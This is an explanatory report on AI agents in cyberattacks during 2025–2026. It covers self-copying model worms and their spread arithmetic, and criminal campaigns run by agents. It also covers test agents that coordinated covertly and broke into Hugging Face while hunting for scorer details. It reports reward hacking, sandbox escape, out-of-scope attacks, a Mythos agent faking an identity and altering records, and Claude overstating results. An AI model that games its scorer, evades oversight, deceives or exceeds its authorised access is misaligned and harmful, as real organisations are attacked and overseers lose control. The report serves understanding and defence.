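Retries make the chain much more likely to succeed. If each copy can make up to 20 attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 99% at the first hop, 85% at the second and 71% at the third, so the chain completes all three hops about 59% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody notices them. Failures often have a common cause, such as a machine the model can't handle, so 59% is probably too high.

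Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain without any saved starting points. The researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each of which already had the address of the next target, and gave one instruction to an agent on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine and installed itself there. The new copy did the same in Finland, and the next one did the same in India. The researchers stopped the chain after these three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This one chain shows that such copying is possible and how quickly it can happen, but not how often it would succeed. If the model's 33% success rate at the first hop held at every hop, about one chain in 27 would get that far without retries.

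### When a population of copies grows

A worm can keep spreading when individual chains of copies end, but only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections. If each copy tries *n* suitable targets and succeeds with probability *p* on each, that average is *n* × *p*.

| Success rate per attempt | Targets each copy must try to break even | Size of the fifth generation if each copy tries 20 targets |
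|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16.7 | 2 |
| 9% | 11.1 | 19 |
| 19% | 5.3 | 792 |
| 33% | 3.0 | 12,523 |

At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 targets to produce one successor on average, compared with just over three at 33%. With 20 targets, it produces an average of 1.2 successors at 6% and 6.6 at 33%. This difference compounds with each generation, so the fifth generation is about 5,000 times as large at the higher rate.

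A worm can die out early by chance even if its number of copies would grow on average. If each copy attacks 20 targets and succeeds against 6% of them on average, an outbreak that starts from one copy would end on its own about two times in three. If someone released ten copies at once, the outbreak would be very unlikely to die out.

Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck for a system like Palisade's outside the laboratory, though they didn't test this. A suitable server is one that the copy can reach and break into and that can also run the model. If only one server in a thousand qualified, Qwen3.6-27B would have to search through more than 3,000 servers to break even.

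### A worm that writes its own attacks

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm that partly gets round the shortage of GPUs (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. Copies on smaller machines contain only the harness and send their queries to a machine that has the model, so the worm can spread to devices far too small to run a language model.

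The researchers released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, meant to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and let each run continue unattended for seven days. On average, it correctly identified the flaws in 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The copies reached an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven.

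In these runs, the model used a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs because they didn't have enough hardware to put real GPUs in every simulated network. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one GPU. They tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a captured GPU machine and start a copy there, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. So they have evidence for each part of a worm that runs on stolen computing power, but the seven-day runs didn't combine those parts.

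The agent obtained full control in 44% of individual attempts, and most failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote rather than a bad choice of method. The worm made up for these failures through repeated attempts, since another copy could attack the same machine in a different way.

Once the model had control of a machine, it installed itself 88% of the time. But it had been bad at this unaided, so the researchers built tools that did most of the installation, and the 88% partly reflects their programming. Air and colleagues made the break-in easy but left the agent to work out the copying, while Guan and colleagues varied the break-ins and helped with the copying. Neither team has shown one small model carrying out varied break-ins and copying itself without help.

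The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, whereas the Morris worm spread to thousands of machines overnight. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Faster chips and better models should make such worms faster, but in 2026 the defenders of such a network would have had days to notice.

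### What a patch can still do

The Toronto worm looks at each machine and writes an attack for whatever it finds, while older worms had fixed sets of attacks. A patch for one flaw therefore protects only the machines that have no other flaw the worm can use. Some of the weaknesses were default passwords and careless settings, which no software update would fix.

Patching still helps because it reduces the number of suitable targets. Suppose each copy reaches ten suitable machines and succeeds against 33% of them, producing an average of 3.3 new copies. If defenders secure half of the machines, the average falls to 1.65 and the worm still grows. They have to secure about 70% to bring it below one. With a success rate of 6% and 20 targets per copy, securing 17% would be enough. A better model therefore raises the share of machines that defenders have to secure, even if the machines haven't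 changed.

Guan and colleagues also argue that a worm could exploit new flaws before companies install the patches. They added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the agent published information about the flaws. The agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is good evidence that a model can exploit a flaw it didn't learn about in training. The researchers also say that such a worm could use new flaws within hours of their disclosure, but people chose these flaws and provided the documents. A worm that had to find reliable information by itself might take longer.

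Someone would also have to keep supplying the information or give the worm a way to collect it. Otherwise, the worm would become less effective as companies fixed the flaws it had information about, though it could still exploit weak passwords and insecure settings for years.

### Why outside experts called the alarm premature

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned in the Guardian that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Several specialists thought this went well beyond the evidence. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He valued the research but expected a company with even moderate monitoring to fare much better. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, Michał Woźniak, an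 independent security specialist, saw no present danger to banks or well-secured company networks, according to Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le* (2026).

Air and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper. They wrote that their targets lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection of real systems, and that real websites rarely expose passwords so readily. They answered that AI hacking is improving separately and that they were mainly studying what happens after a break-in. That is reasonable for a study of copying, but it means their 33% can't be used as a success rate on the internet, where the break-in would be harder.

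The Toronto network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one flaw, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues reply that these limits show how immature their prototype is, not that this kind of threat is unrealistic. The limits don't rule the threat out, but the density of flaws matters. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, each copy would have found about a tenth as many targets, and the worm might have died out.

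O'Reilly's other objection was that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network after every break-in would almost certainly give the intruder away. Air and colleagues reply that large model files are routine traffic on networks with AI hardware, and that their agents moved the files in several different ways. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to discover an intruder. Only machines with AI hardware can host a copy, which strengthens the point about routine traffic. The ten-day figure is less convincing because it comes from human intruders, who generally take care to stay hidden. The Toronto design may weaken O'Reilly's objection further, since most of its copies don't need the weights.

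Other critics were more concerned about who would be behind an attack. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were the more realistic danger in the near term, and that a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly copy itself yet. Air and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating deliberately released worms as a separate threat from rogue AI. They say that a rogue system faces extra barriers, including obtaining its own weights and finding hardware to run them, and that current models may not have any lasting motivation to replicate.

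In October 2026 Anthropic tested whether cheaper hardware could remove one of those barriers. Its researchers studied badly secured household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed it, but in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers also got 15 cheap television boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly.

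The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments didn't demonstrate self-replication because the controlling model was running elsewhere. If that is right, the experiments are evidence that a model can find and set up television boxes, and that the boxes can run a model. Nobody has yet shown that a model running on the boxes can break into more of them.

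## Late 2025 to November 2026: attackers who leave the whole attack to AI

Researchers ran the copying experiments on networks they had prepared. Meanwhile, spies and criminals were using AI agents against real companies, and by the autumn of 2026 some of these attackers did little more than type a goal.

### Spies who approved each stage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing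 a password. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. The percentage measures labour and is a poor guide to control, because a person who did little of the work could still stop the attack by refusing approval.

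Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools.

Some people questioned this account. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how the company had noticed the attack and traced it to China, and who the targets were. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025), no independent agency had confirmed the attribution, which the Chinese embassy called "unfounded speculation". Coretelligent, an IT company, mentions unnamed experts who questioned how new and how large the campaign was.

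Anthropic's figures also call for some caution. The company first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. Its full report gives thousands of requests in total at the peak, at several operations per second, which is hundreds of times slower. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its 80–90% figure may leave out work that the hackers did elsewhere. These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers and perhaps the attribution, but weaker reasons to doubt that an agent did most of the work in several break-ins, especially as outsiders have since confirmed similar attacks.

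### A zero-day exploit, and hackers who still typed commands

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the exploit got past the second login step of a popular tool for managing servers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's makers and thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors had probably hindered them.

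Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for a script. Google argues that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that language models are good at spotting. Even if Google is right, people planned the attack and would have run it.

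Many other hackers were still typing instructions to AI tools. One of them used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* (2026) reports that 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands, or about one prompt for every five commands. In August, Reuters reviewed logs in which a hacker gave short orders to Cursor, a programming tool, and received cheerful advice full of emoji, according to Daily Maverick (2026).

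Other attackers needed very little skill. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes a beginner who broke into 14 organisations and left logs that revealed his identity and location in Addis Ababa. Skill still mattered against better defences. A Russian hacker used AI to get through hundreds of firewalls with weak passwords but gave up on well-secured systems, according to TechRadar's *Russian hacker uses multiple AI tools to break hundreds of firewalls*.

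Agents also got stuck. The security company Deepwatch summarises how one agent failed against its first target and picked another by itself, but couldn't get past the second target's login barriers. The person behind it went back to hacking by hand. Researchers at Unit 42 were able to study the operation because the agent had accidentally put its own files online.

### Fewer than a hundred characters of instructions

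The hacker Reuters described in October 2026 left much more of the work to AI. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source harness popular with hackers, and could watch criminals' agents at work. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries the Reuters story, says the most active of these criminals started on 25 September. This hacker sent agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions that outlined the preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

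The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, or about one in 12. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours, so 100 of them would take about 2,300 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work for one person, and the agents did it in a few weeks. Fagerland estimated that the hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, or $50 per successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says that nobody has confirmed the amount spent and that it was hard to tell which models the agents used.

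When the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting its server to run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, had assumed until this case that such agents would need at least some supervision.

Reuters identified victims independently, and several companies acknowledged an incident, so the break-ins are better established than in most of these cases. The damage is much less clear. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack affected only a site with product support information, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, if any. According to TechRadar, the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems that could be used to steal money later. The hacker had AI carry out the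 break-ins but apparently hadn't yet made money from them.

### Attacks that run on other people's AI

That hacker seems to have paid for the AI, but the operators of the agent Symantec captured meant to avoid paying. Infosecurity Magazine reports that their agent had about 74 tools and looked for AI services that people had left open to the internet, so that it could use them for its reasoning. The security industry calls this LLMjacking. It also keeps the attacker's name off any account that an AI company could close.

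ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that in some cases Google's incident responders handled in 2026, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges in a single day. At Fagerland's estimate of $50 each, that would pay for 2,000 break-ins.

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free harness for security testing that criminals had been using since at least August. The operator gives it a target and an objective. A planning agent divides the objective into tasks for worker agents to carry out, as Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) explains. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says that some attackers got privileged access to a network in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers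 stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

The FBI alert also cited more than 2,250 customer environments in an attack on ConnectWise's cloud backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that these were sign-in attempts, not confirmed breaches. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet but did not establish how many belonged to criminals.

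The developer of ARTEX withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people's copies and a paid version stayed in circulation. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed no sign of refusing requests that looked like security testing.

The ARTEX campaign closest to a released system is one that Amazon observed between 3 October and 5 November. The agents searched for the access keys that let software use commercial AI models, checked that they worked, and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for their search for more. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

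Stolen computing power made the most difference in the illustrative budget for a rogue agent, and this real operation used it. But the agents presumably still needed servers that somebody had rented or stolen for them. Amazon knew about the campaign because the agents had sent requests containing their own records to its decoys, and it couldn't verify the activity elsewhere that those records described. Some of the records may well be false, given how often Claude had invented results a year earlier.

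The operators also directed parts of this campaign themselves. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that they chose the order in which the agents worked through countries and told them to prioritize companies' live sites over personal projects. Sample instructions also excluded government domains and targets in mainland China.

### What Google found on an exposed server

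Three days after the FBI's warning, Google said it had seen attackers find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Google had found a computer that an attacker used to prepare operations and had left open to the internet. The computer held a harness that Google calls exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models. Whenever the makers of a popular web application released a security patch, exploit_agent compared the old code with the new, worked out what the patch had fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit against sites that hadn't installed the patch.

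Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, took this to mean real attacks, and the server did hold data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google doesn't tie the stolen data to any exploit that the system wrote. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, which the operator may have used to get in. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026) points out that Google published no list of victims and no number of successful break-ins. A note in the settings described one AI access key as being for a "pilot", which suggests a trial.

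Google's evidence therefore supports the claim that someone built and ran a system to go from patch to attack without human approval. How often it broke in is unknown. Google's word "first" means only the first such case it had seen. Fagerland had described agents completing break-ins a month earlier, and victims confirmed them. Google also has a commercial interest and promoted its own AI security product in the announcement.

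Unlike the Toronto worm, which relied on people for information about new flaws, exploit_agent found them itself by reading every patch as it came out. This only partly solved the problem, because the flaws already had a fix and the attacks depended on companies being slow to install it. Companies often are slow, but many exploits written with AI don't work. After official patches came out for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, according to ETV Bharat.

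A decoy can provide better evidence that no person is steering, because it records when each step happens. In December, Amazon described an agent that carried out 94 actions on one of its decoys in 12.7 minutes. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the decoy's unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script couldn't have used them at all. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the attacker changed strategy. Amazon has only moderate confidence that no person was steering, and 13 minutes is a short time to go without orders. At the same pace, the Symantec agent would need more than nine days for its 100,000 actions.

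### Who could have stopped each attack

| Case | Who chose the goal | Who chose the targets | Who paid for the AI | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | The hackers | The hackers | Presumably the hackers | The hackers; Anthropic, by closing accounts |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | The criminals | The criminals, who planned a mass attack | Unknown | The criminals; the tool's makers, with a patch |
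| Cairn break-ins, autumn 2026 | The hacker | The hacker, at least by country and type of site | The hacker, about $5,000 | The hacker; companies hosting the models, if they noticed |
| Symantec's captured agent | The operators | The agent, by scanning the internet | Owners of hijacked AI services, by design | Presumably the operators; each owner, for one service |
| ARTEX key thefts, autumn 2026 | The operators | The agents, within the operators' limits | Owners of the stolen keys | The operators; owners and AI companies, by cancelling keys |
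| exploit_agent, autumn 2026 | The operator | Apparently the operator, who favoured French sites | Unknown | The operator; hosting companies, in part |

The zero-day exploit is part of an assisted attack. Of the other five cases, four are delegated attacks and the Symantec agent is a design for one. People chose the goal in every case, and no investigator reported that an operator had lost control. Politico, as relayed by the Ukrainian site inshe.tv, distinguished exploit_agent on the same basis from the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody ordered.

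The last column changed more than the first. In 2025 Anthropic could end the campaign alone by banning accounts, and it took ten days to map the operation and do so. By the autumn of 2026 attackers could switch between several companies' models and stolen keys, and exploit_agent could also use models on machines that no AI company controlled. Even simpler malware was becoming harder for AI companies to cut off. Google's May report describes PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that uses Google's Gemini model to decide where to tap on the victim's screen. Its operators could replace its access key remotely if Google cancelled the old one.

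### Ordinary crime made faster, or a system waiting for its release

Much of the evidence suggests that AI is speeding up ordinary crime in these attacks. Symantec's researchers said their agent used no new techniques. Google found that criminals still relied on stolen passwords and systems without the latest updates, and that the AI tools left traces that made them easier to spot. When the Claude campaign became public, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) pointed out that governments had also been hacking successfully for years without AI.

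The tools could also make mistakes. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that the bitcoin address in one AI-run extortion case may have been hallucinated. If so, the criminals may have had no way to collect a ransom.

On this view, a company needs the same defences as before but has less time to put them in place. This advice is mostly right, but it is about methods, and a released system could use old methods too.

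The more worrying view is that criminals have now built every component of a released system and only have to stop controlling it. By the definition of a released system, this is nearly true. If the hacker using Cairn had died in mid-October, the agents would presumably have kept breaking into shops until the money or the list of sites ran out, and for that short time they would have been a malevolent AI system.

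A system would need more than these operations had in order to last. The operations investigators could watch depended on control software that a person had set up, and no investigator reported agents rebuilding that software elsewhere after it was shut down. Amazon tracked the key thefts for about a month, and people set the priorities for them. Someone could try to add the self-copying that researchers have shown in laboratories, but that would take engineering as well as a decision to leave the system unsupervised.

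Most criminals also have good reasons to stay involved. They need to collect the money, and the ARTEX operators who ruled out Chinese targets presumably wanted to avoid trouble with the police at home. A system that nobody can correct might attack such targets anyway. Accidents seem more likely than deliberate releases, particularly among beginners. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with very little expertise attack many targets at once, and a person who doesn't understand how an attack works may not know how to stop it.

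It is hard to judge how common these attacks are, because many of the known cases were exposed by carelessness. Fagerland found control panels that criminals had left open, Google found an open server, and the agents themselves gave their records to Amazon. Attackers who made no such mistakes would be missing from these cases, as would any agents still running after their operators had gone.

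## Summer and autumn 2026: AI agents that broke into real systems unasked

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a target no person had chosen. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them off the internet. Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the test, but nearly all of those carried on. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their own tests had also acted against real people and organisations.

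### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox.

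The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were broken, because the program couldn't be exploited through the specified flaw. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 tasks, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

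Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The leaders handling the crash didn't understand that agents were using the service to communicate with each other. OpenAI rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

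### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking others for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

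The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments to others. It also had some of them recruit agents whose budgets had nearly run out, for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. They didn't always cooperate well, though. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

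On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents found a way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part. The agents ran commands on 41 servers, copied private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

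The attack had largely subsided before anyone identified the attackers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR classed as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process killed them but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected any OpenAI data.

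By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI stopped the tests, made its role public on 21 July, and later locked away the research model's weights.

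Eleven days passed between the first note and the alert that led to the shutdown. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

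### What the agents were looking for

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Within hours of the first messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked.

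OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

METR used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
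| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or records. METR thinks some of the second group may have wanted the records for what they revealed about the scorer, so the two reports disagree mostly about emphasis.

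These figures are rough. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. But the agents' conduct fits the same explanation. The agent with the large budget hoped that Hugging Face's servers were somehow connected to the test, and it seems to have lost interest when others found no connection. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.)

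### How training can reward a break-in

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. If the program checks the answer but not how the model got it, a successful cheat scores as high as an honest solution.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original and copied it, and was rewarded for the copy. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time that way, and was again rewarded.

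Impossible tasks make the problem worse. When a task can't be solved honestly, only cheating earns a reward, so cheating is all the model can learn from it. A model that gives up early never finds a way to cheat, but OpenAI had trained this one to persist. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that it probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on.

The message-sharing may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains models to divide up work through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to pass messages by other means when the tool was off. The overall rate of this forbidden contact stayed about the same during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

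None of this requires any wish to harm. As Werner argued, a model trained this way may treat a live company as another problem to solve. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. But many seem to have treated the rule as something else the scorer might check, which gave them a reason to hide what they had done.

This explanation depends on OpenAI's account of its own training, which METR could not examine. The rise in cheating during training fits the explanation but doesn't prove that it caused the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents in more depth, to find out which training produced the behaviour and whether the company's remedy would work.

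### Break-ins at other organisations

OpenAI's agents had reached other outside systems too. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's complaint says OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the complaint also mentions foreign government systems that hold medical information.

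On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The earliest incident was in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

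AISI had its own incident two days before Anthropic's announcement. It had given seven models a hacking challenge and run it 122 times. In ten of those runs, or about one in 12, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. The rate would be higher for Mythos 5 alone, which took 17 of those actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to the maintainer of a real software project and used a false identity to vouch for it. When its actions came into question, it altered earlier records and considered using another identity, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but called this the clearest example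 it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the test conditions were deliberately permissive. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some of the companies' safety filters. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do online, though OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions broke a rule in the test's instructions. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He has a point, since agents with no sandbox can reach real targets, but open internet access doesn't explain why one agent invented a colleague to vouch for its code. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI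 was surprised by how proactive the agents were, though it accepted that its test design had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

In September AISI published a safer version of the experiment, in which everything outside the agent was simulated. It counted how often models attacked the software supply chain unasked, by tampering with software that other people would install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on a target outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters off, so the figures don't show how often it would do this for an ordinary customer.

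They do conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as the better-behaved model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that in OpenAI's figures, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be right, because the tests were different. If so, a model can stay within bounds in its makers' tests and still exceed them in other situations, so a score of 0% on one test is a weak guarantee.

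### Were these agents malevolent?

The best reason to think the agents were not malevolent is that nobody has identified a harmful goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents also held back in ways that a system that wanted to do damage would have had no reason to. One realised it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided against it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and a third vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. They did all this while breaking into a company.

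The test conditions also explain much of the agents' behavior. The agents had impossible tasks, very large computing budgets and a mistaken idea about the scorer. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised outside systems while taking ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model used the harness and instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. Different conditions might well have prevented the attack.

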